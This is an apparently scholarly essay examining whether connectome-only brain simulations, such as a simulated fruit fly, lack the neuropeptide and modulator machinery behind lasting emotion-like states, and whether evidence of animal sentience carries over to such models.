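Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, treat an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system. Certain stimuli trigger this state, which then causes behaviour and changes in the body. They ask whether flies have states with the general properties that human emotions share, rather than whether flies have fear or anger, which are human categories. Later work usually lists four such properties: persistence, scalability, valence and generalization.

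*Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (Tee, Young and colleagues, 2023) compared a state in the worm with this list. The researchers put worms on a small patch of food and passed an alternating current through the agar. The worms sped up from about 0.1 mm per second to between 0.2 and 0.3 mm per second, and left the food.

| Property | Meaning | Result in shocked worms |
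|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The state outlasts its trigger | After 5 seconds at 30 volts, worms stayed fast for about 1.5 minutes |
| Scalability | A stronger trigger has a stronger or longer effect | After 45 seconds at 75 volts, they stayed fast for over 2 minutes |
| Valence | The state is positive or negative | Worms ignored food while they were fast |
| Generalization | Different triggers can cause the same state, and it changes responses to other stimuli | The shock changed how worms responded to food |

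The evidence for persistence is good, but the evidence for scalability is less clear, because a full minute at 75 volts did not increase the worms' speed. For valence and generalization, Tee's team relies on a single observation, that shocked worms ignore food. A worm might ignore food because it is highly active, without being in a bad state. Showing that an animal later avoids a place where it has been in the state would be more convincing. Conditioned place preference tests work this way, and *Examining affective structure in chickens* uses one to measure all four properties.

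Flies also have states that fit the list. A shadow passing overhead puts them into a fear-like state, and the Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* (2018) reports that researchers have measured its persistence, scalability and generalization. Strong, repeated puffs of air make flies more active for about ten minutes and unusually easy to startle, according to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, flies explored an open arena after social isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock, and their movements changed more the longer the treatment had lasted.

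### Reflexes, arousal and feelings

A reflex is a quick response that ends soon after its stimulus. It can scale with the stimulus, as a harder tap on the knee may produce a bigger jerk, so scalability alone is poor evidence of affect. Persistence and generalization better distinguish affect from reflex.

Arousal is a state of heightened activity and responsiveness. It can be persistent and scalable without being good or bad. An animal can be just as aroused when it chases food as when it flees a predator. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science identifies valence, which is how good or bad a state is, as the key feature that distinguishes affect from other mental functions. Arousal is also not a single quantity. Anderson and Adolphs cite evidence that flies have at least two forms of it, which dopamine regulates in opposite directions through the same type of receptor.

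Anderson and Adolphs think that, for now, only verbal reports can establish that a subject feels something, which limits studies of feelings to humans. They argue that biologists can still study the underlying states in animals, just as they study animal vision without explaining conscious sight. They also cite some evidence that people can have emotions they are not aware of. *Animal emotion* points out that their definition puts "subjective" in brackets when it lists the responses an emotion causes, because they don't expect every animal to have subjective responses.

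Some researchers prefer not to use the word "emotion" for states in other animals. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes how Joseph LeDoux reserves it for humans and speaks of "survival circuits" in other species. This dispute is partly about words, but it also matters for interpreting the experiments on worms, flies and mice described below, because they can show that an animal's state has all four properties without showing that the animal feels anything.

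### Touch without arousal

When someone taps its dish, a worm reflexively backs away for a few seconds, then crawls forwards faster than usual for up to two minutes. In *An Afferent Neuropeptide System Transmits Mechanosensory Signals Triggering Sensitization and Arousal* (2018), Chew, Tanizawa and colleagues found that the worm needs a neuropeptide to crawl faster but not to back away.

Five taps sped worms up more than one tap did, and for longer. Heat, rough handling and unpleasant smells also sped them up, but an attractive smell did not. Taps also made worms more sensitive to other threats. After a touch, ASH, a neuron that detects harmful stimuli, responded more strongly to a repellent chemical, and activating ASH with light made worms back further away.

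The team then deleted *flp-20*, a gene for three similar peptides that the touch neurons make. Worms without it still backed away normally from a gentle touch. But they sped up less after a tap, and touch no longer made ASH more sensitive. Restoring the gene in the touch neurons alone brought both effects back.

The peptides act mainly on RID, the neuron that has few, weak synapses but seems to signal widely in the worm atlas. A touch activated RID in 79 percent of trials in normal worms, 38 percent in worms without the main FLP-20 receptor, and 11 percent in worms without FLP-20. Activating RID with light was enough to strengthen the response to ASH.

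RID has no synapse or gap junction with ASH. A connectome-only model of the worm could therefore reproduce the reflex but would have no direct route from RID to ASH. When Chew's team reduced UNC-31 in RID alone, both the faster crawling and the sensitivity to ASH declined. Losing UNC-31 can also weaken ordinary synapses, but this matters less here because RID has no known classical transmitter. What RID releases to affect ASH is still unclear. Reducing an enzyme that many worm peptides need made no significant difference to the sensitivity, so the signal may be a peptide that doesn't need that enzyme.

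This is strong evidence that a lasting state can depend on peptides while the matching reflex does not, but it is weaker evidence about affect. The state persists and scales, and unpleasant stimuli trigger it, but its effects are narrow. A tap did not strengthen the response to a second tap, and one unpleasant smell sped worms up without making ASH more sensitive. The team calls the state "arousal", which seems right.

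### A lasting aggressive state in mice

The most direct evidence linking peptides to something like an emotion comes from mice. A group of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, controls aggression. The activity of these neurons behaves roughly like a line attractor, a pattern that lets a network hold a value for some time.

A single moving point can stand for the activity of the whole group. If the group has a line attractor, the point soon returns to a particular line after a push to one side, but stays put after a push along the line. Its position on the line can represent how aggressive the mouse is, and the more slowly it drifts back along the line, the longer the aggression lasts. A line attractor could therefore account for both scalability and persistence.

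Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by changing neural activity directly. They held each mouse's head still while it watched other mice fight, and used light to stimulate individually chosen neurons. When they stimulated neurons that contribute to the line, the effects of successive pulses added up and lasted. When they pushed the activity off the line, it quickly returned. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar return after brief inhibition in female mice.

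Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues, in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), tested whether this persistence requires neuropeptides. They used gene editing in adult mice to disrupt the receptors for two of them, oxytocin and vasopressin, only in the aggression neurons. They recorded calcium in single neurons as the mice moved freely.

The edited mice attacked less. Their neurons were less persistently active, and the line attractor disappeared. But overall activity fell only slightly, and the neurons still distinguished between male and female intruders, and between behaviours, almost as well as before.

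The experiment shows that this line attractor needs peptide signalling, but not that peptides alone can maintain it. Vinograd's team found that the neurons contributing to the line affected each other selectively, and that the attractor was more stable in mice where these links were stronger. They measured the links by stimulating one neuron and watching the others. As in the worm atlas, this method doesn't reveal how the signal travels. Their simulations matched the data best when they combined dense connections with slow transmission.

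### Why slow signals help

A simple equation shows why a network might need both. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, and its activity $x$ follows

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+wx+I$$

where $I$ is the input, $\tau$ is the time the activity would take to fade without feedback, and $w$ is the strength of the feedback. When the input ends, the activity fades with a time constant of $\tau/(1-w)$.

In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, the membrane time constant $\tau$ is 20 ms. With that $\tau$, a state with a time constant of ten minutes requires a $w$ of 0.99997. If the connections are 1 percent too weak, the state's time constant drops to about 2 seconds. If they are 1 percent too strong, the activity grows without limit. If a slower signal with a $\tau$ of 10 seconds carries the feedback, the required $w$ is 0.983, and connections that are 1 percent too weak still give a time constant of over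 six minutes.

Fast synapses can therefore sustain a state in principle, but their strengths have to be almost perfect, and synapse counts are far too imprecise to set them. A loop that switches on and stays on needs much less precision, but it has only two levels, so it can't represent mild and severe versions of the same state. It is hard to make a state both lasting and graded, as persistence and scalability together require.

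Real brains may have other solutions. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) leaves the mechanism open and lists single-cell properties, network connections and modulators as candidates.

### Flies that stay angry

A fly can also stay aggressive after the trigger has gone. Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues found that activating eight to ten P1 neurons made male flies more likely to fight, and that the effect could last for minutes (*P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, 2015). Weak activation was enough to cause fighting, but males extended a wing, as they do in courtship, only when activation was stronger.

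Another group of neurons, pCd, helps maintain the state that P1 starts. *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* reports that the two groups have no synapses with each other and that the circuit behind the persistence is unresolved. P1 neurons also receive dopamine, which affects the drive to mate over hours. A wired loop involving pCd may sustain the state, but these findings don't establish that.

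Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) tested a loop previously found in the connectome (*Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*). Two types of neuron that promote aggression in females, aIPg and pC1d, connect strongly to each other, and aIPg neurons also excite one another. This wiring looks like a good way to keep activity going.

Chiu's team separated pairs of female flies with a sliding door and activated their aIPg neurons with light for 30 seconds. Ten minutes later they removed the door, and the flies fought more than controls did. The flies had been apart until then, so they weren't just continuing an earlier fight. In preliminary tests, the effect was gone after 30 minutes. Activating pC1d alone had no lasting effect.

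The loop does not seem to explain the lasting aggression. When the team stimulated either type of neuron, calcium in both types faded with a time constant of between 5 and 20 seconds. Even with a time constant of 20 seconds, less than 5 percent of the response would remain after a minute. Silencing pC1d also did not significantly reduce the lasting aggression after aIPg activation, but the flies could interact throughout that test, and fighting itself may have kept them aggressive. The calcium recordings avoid this problem, although they come from flies with their heads held still.

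The state could instead depend on neurons further along the circuit, connected by ordinary synapses, or on neuropeptides. The aIPg neurons make the peptide sNPF, but nobody in this study tested whether it matters, so the evidence that peptides sustain aggression in flies is still circumstantial. Someone who activated aIPg in a connectome-only model might find that the loop kept the neurons firing and wrongly conclude that this explains the fly's aggression.

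There is better evidence that modulators contribute to arousal in flies. Chew and colleagues cite work linking responses to environmental threats to dopamine and to a family of peptides related to tachykinin. Like the worm's response to taps, these responses don't establish valence.

Much of the evidence on aggression comes from one group. Anderson, who helped write the definition of emotion in terms of general properties, is also an author of the mouse papers on aggression and of both fly studies by Hoopfer and Chiu. Similar experiments by researchers who define affect differently would help. The shared authorship isn't a reason to reject the results, though, and some of them go against a hypothesis the group might have liked.

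### What the wiring may still contain

Valence is the strongest case for something affective remaining in the wiring. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar activates the motor neuron for feeding and a bitter taste cancels that response, as in a real fly. The model uses only mapped synapses to separate a stimulus that should be eaten from one that should be rejected. This is the valence of a stimulus rather than of a lasting state, but it is part of what affect requires.

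The mushroom body, the fly's memory centre, is a more interesting case because flies use it to learn what is good and bad. Its Kenyon cells respond to smells and synapse onto output neurons, which push the fly towards approach or avoidance. Different dopamine neurons respond to reward and punishment, and mostly reach different zones of the mushroom body. When a smell comes with punishment, dopamine changes the strength of the synapses between the active Kenyon cells and the output neurons in the zone where it is released. The fly then tends to avoid that smell.

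The connectome includes synapses from all three kinds of neuron. It shows which dopamine neurons reach which outputs, so it captures much of the division between good and bad. Shiu's model can't learn because its weights are fixed. A modeller could add a learning rule without adding new connections, but the connectome would still not show what the mapped fly had already learned.

Wiring can also support generalization. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes a "fan-in/fan-out" arrangement that many species share. Signals from different stimuli converge on one state, which then drives several responses. A connectome records converging and diverging connections, but it doesn't show whether the neurons where they meet hold a state.

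There is some evidence that wired circuits can hold a graded value, despite the precision the equation above requires. Mountoufaris and colleagues point to the fly's internal compass, in which recurrent connections help neurons track which way the fly is facing. The compass isn't affective, since a heading is neither good nor bad, but it suggests that persistence doesn't always need slow modulators.

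The shocked worms are a more direct counterexample. Tee's team tested mutants that cannot make dopamine, serotonin, tyramine or octopamine normally, and most responded much like ordinary worms. Mutants with a defective *egl-3*, a gene needed to process most peptides, responded more weakly during the milder shock. But they then stayed fast for much longer than normal worms, so in this case peptides shorten the state.

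Something else must therefore keep the worms moving fast, perhaps the wiring or the neurons' own channels. Insulin-like peptides aren't ruled out either, because they don't need *egl-3*. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing peptides and monoamines removes lasting states. Worms lacking the serotonin receptor MOD-1 and the PDF receptor also still roam and dwell, though in short bouts.

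### What else the missing parts do

The claim that little besides affect is lost is more clearly wrong. Even FLP-20, which looks like an arousal signal in the tapping experiments, has other functions. Over the long term, it acts on the worm's smell circuits to weaken the response to attractive smells. Worms also need it to remember that they have got used to repeated taps. Chew and colleagues conclude that FLP-20 carries information about touch rather than acting as a general arousal signal.

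More widely, no separate set of peptides is reserved for affect, so a modeller could not identify one and add it back. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues list feeding, sleep, reproduction and learning among the functions that peptides help control. In the worm's oxygen-sensing circuit, many of the most complex peptide links rely on a shared set of four peptide genes and three receptors that each respond to several peptides.

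The role of peptides in feeding and sleep partly supports the claim, since hunger and tiredness are arguably affective. An animal's hunger may well be bad for it, and the fish that gave up swimming in the futility experiments may have been in a bad state too. But other missing parts are needed for tasks that don't require a state with valence: a fly needs gap junctions to jump quickly, a worm needs calcium spikes to time its defecation, and glia stop potassium from building up around neurons.

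There is also no single modulator for affect among those that change behaviour. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports that mating and a lack of yeast, the fly's source of protein, change feeding in similar ways but through different forms of modulation. So two states that produce similar behaviour may depend on different parts missing from a connectome-only model.

A connectome-only model is unlikely to lack only affect. It will also get some movements, rhythms and responses to the environment wrong. If the model fails to stay aggressive or hungry, a modeller can't assume that the failure is specifically affective.

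### Duration, intensity and context

The wiring probably contains much of what makes a stimulus attractive or aversive, but the missing parts often determine how long a state lasts, how strong it becomes and when it occurs. In mice without the two peptide receptors, neurons still responded differently to different intruders, but their activity no longer persisted normally. Worms without FLP-20 still pulled back from a touch but were less aroused afterwards. Recent hunger changes how worms respond to serotonin, even though their wiring stays the same.

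Modulators often create persistence, but the fly's compass and the shocked worms are exceptions. The evidence is also uneven. The best test of a lasting state that resembles an emotion was in mice, the best evidence in worms concerns arousal, and the peptide explanation for persistent aggression in flies is only a suggestion.

How much one concedes by accepting the weaker claim depends on the definition of affect. If valence is enough, a connectome-only model could have a crude form of affect whenever it sorts stimuli into good and bad. If a state must also persist and vary in strength, a model without control of duration and intensity could have no affective state at all, only reflexes for approach and avoidance. Anderson and Adolphs's approach supports the stricter definition, although they treat the general properties as building blocks and don't say how much of each a state needs.

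Duration and intensity would also matter morally if the states were felt. *Examining affective structure in chickens* points out that some punishing stimuli may have mild but long-lasting effects, while others have powerful but brief ones. A model that got the valence right but the duration wrong could make a brief effect long-lasting, or a long-lasting effect brief.

One useful experiment in flies would be to remove the sNPF receptors from the neurons that aIPg contacts and repeat Chiu's test with the sliding door. If the females no longer fought after ten minutes apart but still fought during stimulation, the persistence would depend on a signal that the connectome omits. If they fought as much as before, a wired loop further along the circuit would become a more likely explanation.

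## Whether evidence of sentience carries over from the animal to the model

If that experiment showed that a peptide keeps female flies aggressive, it would explain a lasting state in the fly. It would not show whether that state feels bad, or whether a model of the fly's brain feels anything. Nobody has a direct test for sentience in a model, so people tend to start from what they believe about the animal. In 2026, some people publicly extended those beliefs to the model.

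### What people said about the simulated fly

When Eon Systems released its video in March 2026, its founder called the simulated fly "a real uploaded animal". In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) added that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but Eon takes the possibility that it has experience seriously and is working to give it a rich environment. Andregg also claims 91 percent "behavior accuracy" for a brain model with very simple neurons. That figure comes from experiments by Shiu and colleagues, none of which tested whether the model had anything like pain or a lasting hunger.

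In one online discussion, a participant reasoned that Eon had fully copied the fly's brain, so the simulated fly should in theory feel pleasure and pain too. They asked whether running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions would increase the world's total welfare. Another participant leaned towards giving the simulation moral consideration, but became much less confident after reading Eon's more cautious technical account.

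Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, called the video and the upload claim misleading. He had privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Hayworth was objecting to the word "uploaded", not to a claim about feelings, but his objection also affects the argument that the fly should feel pain, because that argument assumes the copy is complete in every respect that matters.

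### The argument against transfer

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. The evidence that an animal is sentient consists of markers, together with its kinship to other animals that are probably sentient.
2. The markers depend on certain machinery, such as the slow signals that keep a state going.
3. A connectome-only model lacks that machinery.
4. Evidence carries over from the animal to the model only if they share the machinery that explains the markers.

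It follows that the evidence does not carry over to the model. This removes a reason to believe that the model is sentient, but it does not show that the model feels nothing. Someone who accepts the argument should give the model the same probability of sentience they would have given it if nobody had ever studied flies, which may be low but need not be zero.

The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. Peptides and monoamines control how long some states last, but shocked worms can stay aroused without normal monoamines. The other three premises also have problems.

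### What counts as evidence, and what the model lacks

Premise 1 leaves out evidence from theories of consciousness. In *Worry About Sentient AI*, Strickland interviews Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, who suggests looking below behaviour for features that these theories link to consciousness. In global workspace theory, for example, information from different parts of the brain competes for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information back to the rest of the brain.

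If someone thinks flies are sentient because their wiring supports a global workspace, part of that evidence could carry over to a connectome-only model, which keeps the wiring. But the model's activity would also have to function as a workspace. In Shiu and colleagues' simulation, even strong sugar input leaves almost all the neurons silent, which is hard to describe as a global broadcast.

Premise 3 is mostly true of current fly models, but the reason varies with the marker. An animal that learns to avoid a place where it was hurt must change its synapses, and the weights in Shiu's model are fixed. An animal that accepts bitter food only when it is very hungry must keep track of its hunger, but the model weighs sugar against bitterness the same way every time. Caring for an injury is a less clear case. The model can start grooming when touch neurons fire, but continuing to tend an injured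 leg after the touch has ended would probably require some lasting state.

Some of these gaps would be easier to fill than others. For example, a later connectome-based model with an added learning rule might learn to avoid a toxic smell even if it included no neuropeptides. Premise 3 therefore has to be checked for each model and each marker.

### Four to one in a fly

What if a model does show a marker? The answer depends on how likely the marker would be without sentience. In terms of odds,

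$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{marker}\mid\text{sentient})}{P(\text{marker}\mid\text{not sentient})}$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The table uses invented numbers to compare a living fly that tends an injury with a simulated fly that its builders adjusted until it tended one too.

| | Living fly | Simulated fly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the marker if sentient | 80% | 95% |
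| Chance of the marker if not sentient | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.06 |
| Probability of sentience before the marker | 20% | 20% |
| After one marker | 50% | 21% |
| After three independent markers | 94% | 23% |

The simulation's behaviour may look identical to the fly's, but its builders would probably have produced that behaviour whether or not the simulation felt anything. Starting both at a 20 percent probability of sentience favours the simulation, because the fly's starting probability already takes into account its kinship with other animals. The 94 percent figure is probably also too high, since markers in a real animal are unlikely to be independent.

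Birch describes a related "gaming problem" with large language models. They learn from human writing, which includes plenty of information about what persuades people that someone has feelings, so their descriptions of feelings are poor evidence that they have any. A simulated fly has no such information. Birch thinks the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains, and he would take their markers of sentience at face value.

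Carrying over behavioural evidence of sentience from the animal to the model is reasonable if the behaviour comes from copied neurons without further adjustment. It is less reasonable for the Eon fly, whose walking comes from controllers trained on real flies, or for the digital sphinx, which walks like a fly but has a worm's wiring. The builders of both models aimed for fly-like walking, though not to fake sentience, so the walking is weak evidence of what produced it.

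A marker that appears without tuning is more interesting. Suppose a connectome-only model began to tend its injuries, much as Shiu's model reproduced the weak effect of one class of taste neuron without being adjusted to do so. Either the wiring is enough for sentience, or the marker doesn't require sentience. Someone who is sure that the model feels nothing has to choose the second explanation, and should then treat the marker as weaker evidence of sentience in living flies too. For example, suppose the prior probability that a living fly is sentient is 20 percent, and a sentient fly has an 80 percent chance of showing the marker. If the chance of the marker in a non-sentient fly rises from 20 to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and the living fly's probability of sentience falls from 50 to 33 percent.

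### The machinery behind the marker and behind the feeling

Premise 4 is too strict if it requires the same parts. Related worm species often share a peptide link but use different molecules for it, which would be a strange reason to stop comparing them. The premise is more plausible if it requires only mechanisms that do the same job.

A deeper problem is that the machinery behind a marker may not be the machinery behind the feeling. A peptide might make an injured fly protect its leg for an hour, while the pain itself depends on wiring. A model without the peptide would then stop protecting the leg but still be in pain. So the important question is whether the model has whatever the fly's sentience depends on, which we can call its basis. Ignoring the chance that the model is sentient for some unrelated reason,

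$$P(\text{model sentient})\approx P(\text{fly sentient})\times P(\text{model has the basis}\mid\text{fly sentient})$$

Suppose the second factor is 10 percent. If a new experiment raises the probability that flies are sentient from 20 to 50 percent, the probability for the model rises from 2 to 5 percent. The evidence carries over, but it raises the model's probability by only a tenth as many percentage points. The argument against transfer is therefore a better reason to discount the evidence than to ignore it. The mechanisms behind the markers still matter, because they are one of the few clues to what the basis of sentience might be.

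### How much has to match

The second factor depends on grain, the level of detail at which two systems must match to count as doing the same thing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, define a whole-brain emulation as a computer system that mirrors the brain's causal structure "to a selected level of detail", and the dispute is over which level to select.

David Chalmers argues that experience depends on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, and not on what the parts are made of. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes the thought experiment behind this view. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the original neurons would. The person's behaviour never changes, so if their experience faded or vanished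 along the way, they would still talk about it as though nothing had happened. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences.

Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If experience depends on the material, replacing the neurons would change the experience, and the person might not notice.

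Even if Chalmers is right, his argument gives little reason to think a connectome-only model is sentient. It assumes silicon devices that copy each neuron's responses in all situations, but the identical units in Shiu's model can't hold a plateau or become more excitable when a modulator reaches them. Someone could therefore accept his principle and still think it unlikely that the Eon fly feels anything. The argument that the copied fly should feel pain requires a much better copy as well as Chalmers's principle.

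In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) asks whether anything except a brain could have a brain's functional organisation. She argues that the job a part does limits what it can be made of. Seth gives her example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it in an unfeasibly large number of places. Cao also cites signalling by ATP, the molecule that zebrafish glia release when swimming is futile. These examples give reason to doubt that the replacement in Chalmers's story could be carried out, but they do not contradict his claim that the same organisation would bring the same experience.

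Cao is more open about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's functions matter. This fits the fly model, which predicts one second of feeding fairly well but has no lasting hunger. But Cao acknowledges that very fine-grained functionalism leads towards biological chauvinism, the view that only creatures with the right biology have minds.

A standard of similarity detailed enough to exclude the model may also exclude the fly. Flies have octopamine where vertebrates have noradrenaline, and their brains are laid out very differently from ours. If every chemical detail matters, the evidence from humans and other mammals may not carry over to flies, which would leave less evidence of sentience in the fly to transfer to the model. Accepting the fly and rejecting the model requires a standard coarse enough to include insects but finer than a wiring diagram.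 The presence of slow modulators is a natural candidate for that standard, because flies and mammals both have them even when the molecules differ.

Seth holds biological naturalism, the claim that only living things can be conscious. He distinguishes simulating a process from realising it: a computer forecasting rain doesn't get wet. A simulation of a brain would be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which he doubts. He also connects the good or bad character of emotions to the brain's task of keeping the body alive. The simulated fly has no energy reserves and no living body to maintain, so on this view, adding equations for its missing peptides would not give it feelings.

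Seth says that his arguments challenge the possibility of sentient silicon without disproving it. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, some machines could have them too, though a connectome-only model would still lack most of them.

In Seth's account, Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing a brain's living parts with silicon would change how it works inside and eventually how it behaves, because metabolism, electric fields and the exact timing of signals all affect neurons. Chalmers's argument depends on behaviour staying the same, and if it changes, there is no particular reason to think experience would be preserved.

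This disagreement affects whether markers are evidence of sentience in a model. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism. The first, which is how he reads Godfrey-Smith, holds that living processes make possible some abilities that ordinary computers will never match in practice. The second holds that a computer could match an animal's behaviour and broad functions and still feel nothing. If the first view is right, a model's missing biology should eventually show up as missing behaviour, so markers remain useful. If the second is right, no marker in a program is evidence of sentience.

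Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks whether copying a person's connectome would copy their mind. He points out that drugs can make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the connectome. In his view, consciousness must therefore depend either on the biological machinery itself or on functions below the level of whole neurons. A wiring diagram would be inadequate in both cases.

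The evidence from drugs shows only that the connectome does not determine which state a brain is in. It doesn't show that a system with only the connectome would have no states, because a person feels something both when calm and when excited. A simulated fly might have experiences whose strength and duration are nothing like a real fly's. Mandelbaum also worries that an upload might lack valence, and with it any desire or motivation to act. The Eon fly walks to food, but he notes that cars and calculators do things without motivation, because people designed them to.

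Birch takes emulation more seriously than any of these critics. He tells Strickland that copying an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI, and that an emulated mouse brain might be sentient if it re-created "all the same computations". He does not consider the worm a candidate for sentience on current evidence, so a perfect emulation of one would not be a candidate either. For an insect, his test is whether the emulation shows the pattern of behaviour that made the insect a candidate. Current fly models fail this test. Future ones could pass it, but that would not settle the dispute about grain.

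Seth also mentions that researchers can test whether a coarse description of a system predicts its behaviour so well that finer detail adds nothing. A wiring diagram fails this test for the worm, because fed and hungry worms with the same wiring respond differently to the same serotonin neuron. A description that also included modulators and recent feeding might pass without listing every molecule. Modellers could use the test to judge whether they have enough detail to predict behaviour, but not whether they have enough for feeling.

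### A living animal without the same signals

The mutant worms without UNC-31 lack many peptide and monoamine signals, as a connectome-only model does. If lacking these signals stops evidence of sentience from carrying over to the model, it seems it should also stop evidence from carrying over from a normal worm to the mutant. Flies bred without dopamine in the brain raise the same problem and are the better test, because flies are stronger candidates for sentience than worms.

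Very few people would conclude that such a fly feels nothing. People with Parkinson's disease lose many of their dopamine neurons, and nobody doubts that they can feel pain. It would be inconsistent to treat dopamine as essential to sentience in the model but not in the animal.

One possible solution is to compare everything that is missing. The table adds a third system, a model with realistic modulators but the wrong connections.

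| | Worm without UNC-31 | Connectome-only model | Model with modulators, wrong wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides and monoamines | Much reduced | Absent or treated as fast transmitters | Simulated |
| Wiring | Present, with some weaker synapses | Copied, with guessed strengths | Wrong |
| Ion channels and glia | Present | Mostly absent | Depends on the model |
| Parts nobody has identified | Nearly all present | Absent, unless the wiring captures them | Absent |

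The last row shows what the mutant gains from being related to normal worms. It differs from them in one gene out of about 20,000, so it has almost everything else that sentience might depend on, including parts that no biologist has thought of, whereas a model contains only what its builders put in. *What it's like to be a worm*, an essay by someone who has worked with such mutants, argues that the worm's nervous system looks simple only if processes inside its cells don't matter much. If the essay is right, the last row could cover many things that the model lacks.

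In the earlier formula, the probability of having the basis might be 90 percent for the mutant and 10 percent for the model. Someone who thinks a normal animal has a 50 percent chance of being sentient would give the mutant 45 percent and the model 5 percent. So a person can deny that the evidence carries over to the model without having equal doubt about the mutant.

If the same person is 80 percent sure that an animal needs a particular signal to be sentient, they can give an animal that completely lacks the signal at most a 10 percent chance of being sentient (half of the remaining 20 percent). If that seems far too low for a living fly, the person was too sure about the signal. This reasoning applies less strictly to the worms, because worms without UNC-31 still release some peptides.

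Kinship is also limited as evidence, since a single mutation could remove exactly the part that matters. Researchers therefore need to look for markers in the mutant itself. For example, the shocked worms that couldn't process most of their peptides still had a lasting state, even though the missing peptides might have suggested otherwise.

The model also has something like kinship with the fly. Its builders copied its connections from a real fly, so it includes whatever evolution built into the wiring, whether or not anyone understands it. A language model inherits nothing like this from an insect, which is a good reason to think a connectome-only fly is more likely than a language model to have fly-like feelings, even if both probabilities are small.

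### The right signals with the wrong wiring

A model with modulators but the wrong connections has the opposite problem. Premise 3 doesn't apply to it, because it includes the slow signals. The model might enter a state that lasts for minutes, varies in strength and changes how it responds to other stimuli. But if the builders had shuffled its connections, sugar might trigger that state and injury might not.

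Evidence from the fly would not tell us much about this model either. The markers depend on the wiring that connects an injury to the state and the state to suitable behaviour, as well as on the signals that make the state last. The argument against transfer therefore applies whenever a model lacks an important part of what explains the marker, not only when it lacks peptides or monoamines.

The miswired model might still feel something. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a human emulation whose builders initially set many of its parameters to averages over thousands of brains. At first its activity is so disordered that it would be a stretch to say it has beliefs or desires, and it is unclear whether it is conscious. After much adjustment, it resembles a person who is dreaming or psychotic, and plausibly has sensations and emotions. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who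 studies the ethics of brain emulation, warns that early, flawed scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations that we would have a duty to look after.

Both examples start from a human brain, whose sentience isn't in doubt. For a fly, it is uncertain whether the animal is sentient, as well as whether the copy is. Still, the miswired model is in one respect more worrying than the connectome-only one, because if it has bad states, they could start for no recognisable reason and last a long time, and they might not show in its behaviour.

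### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg, who also advises Eon, would put the burden of proof on those who deny that an emulation has feelings. Gizmodo quotes his suggestion that it might be best to assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental processes" as the original. His paper *Ethics of brain emulations* calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. The principle seems to mean that if doing something to a mouse would be wrong, we should assume that doing it to an emulated mouse would be wrong too.

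This is a rule about how to act, so a low probability of sentience does not refute it. Bradley and Saad likewise assume that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Computer models are also easy to copy. If a laboratory runs a million copies of a fly model that has a 1 percent chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient copies is 10,000, even though either all of them are sentient or none are.

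Some precautions would take very little effort. For example, researchers who want to study walking could leave the simulated pain sensors switched off. Such precautions would let them work without first settling the dispute about grain, which could take decades. They would also guard against self-interest, since the people best placed to judge whether a model suffers are often the ones who want to experiment on it.

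It is less clear which models the rule covers. Cision's *Can software suffer?* quotes Sandberg's description of an emulation as a model so faithful that its internal causal structure is "essentially the same" as the original brain's. A connectome-only fly model doesn't meet that description. Yet the suggestion in Gizmodo refers to whatever someone is "trying to emulate", which seems to include failed attempts. On that reading, a very crude program would qualify as long as its author meant it to emulate a fly. The rule may not cover any existing fly model if the model has to be faithful.

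Applying the rule literally can also lead to worse decisions. Simulated flies might one day replace living ones in some experiments. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, 1,000 living flies count as 500 expected sentient animals and 1,000 models as 50, so the replacement looks like a large improvement. Someone who assumes that the models feel whatever flies feel would see no improvement. The assumption works better as a reason to avoid needless harm than for comparing a model with a living animal.

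A researcher can therefore deny that evidence of sentience transfers from the animal to the model and still follow a weaker version of Sandberg's rule in the laboratory. But researchers can't always tell from the animal what would be good for the model. The kind of rich environment Andregg promises may well benefit a real fly, which can explore, learn and get hungry. The Eon fly can't form long-term memories and doesn't get hungry, so even someone who assumed it was sentient would have little idea whether a richer environment improved its life.

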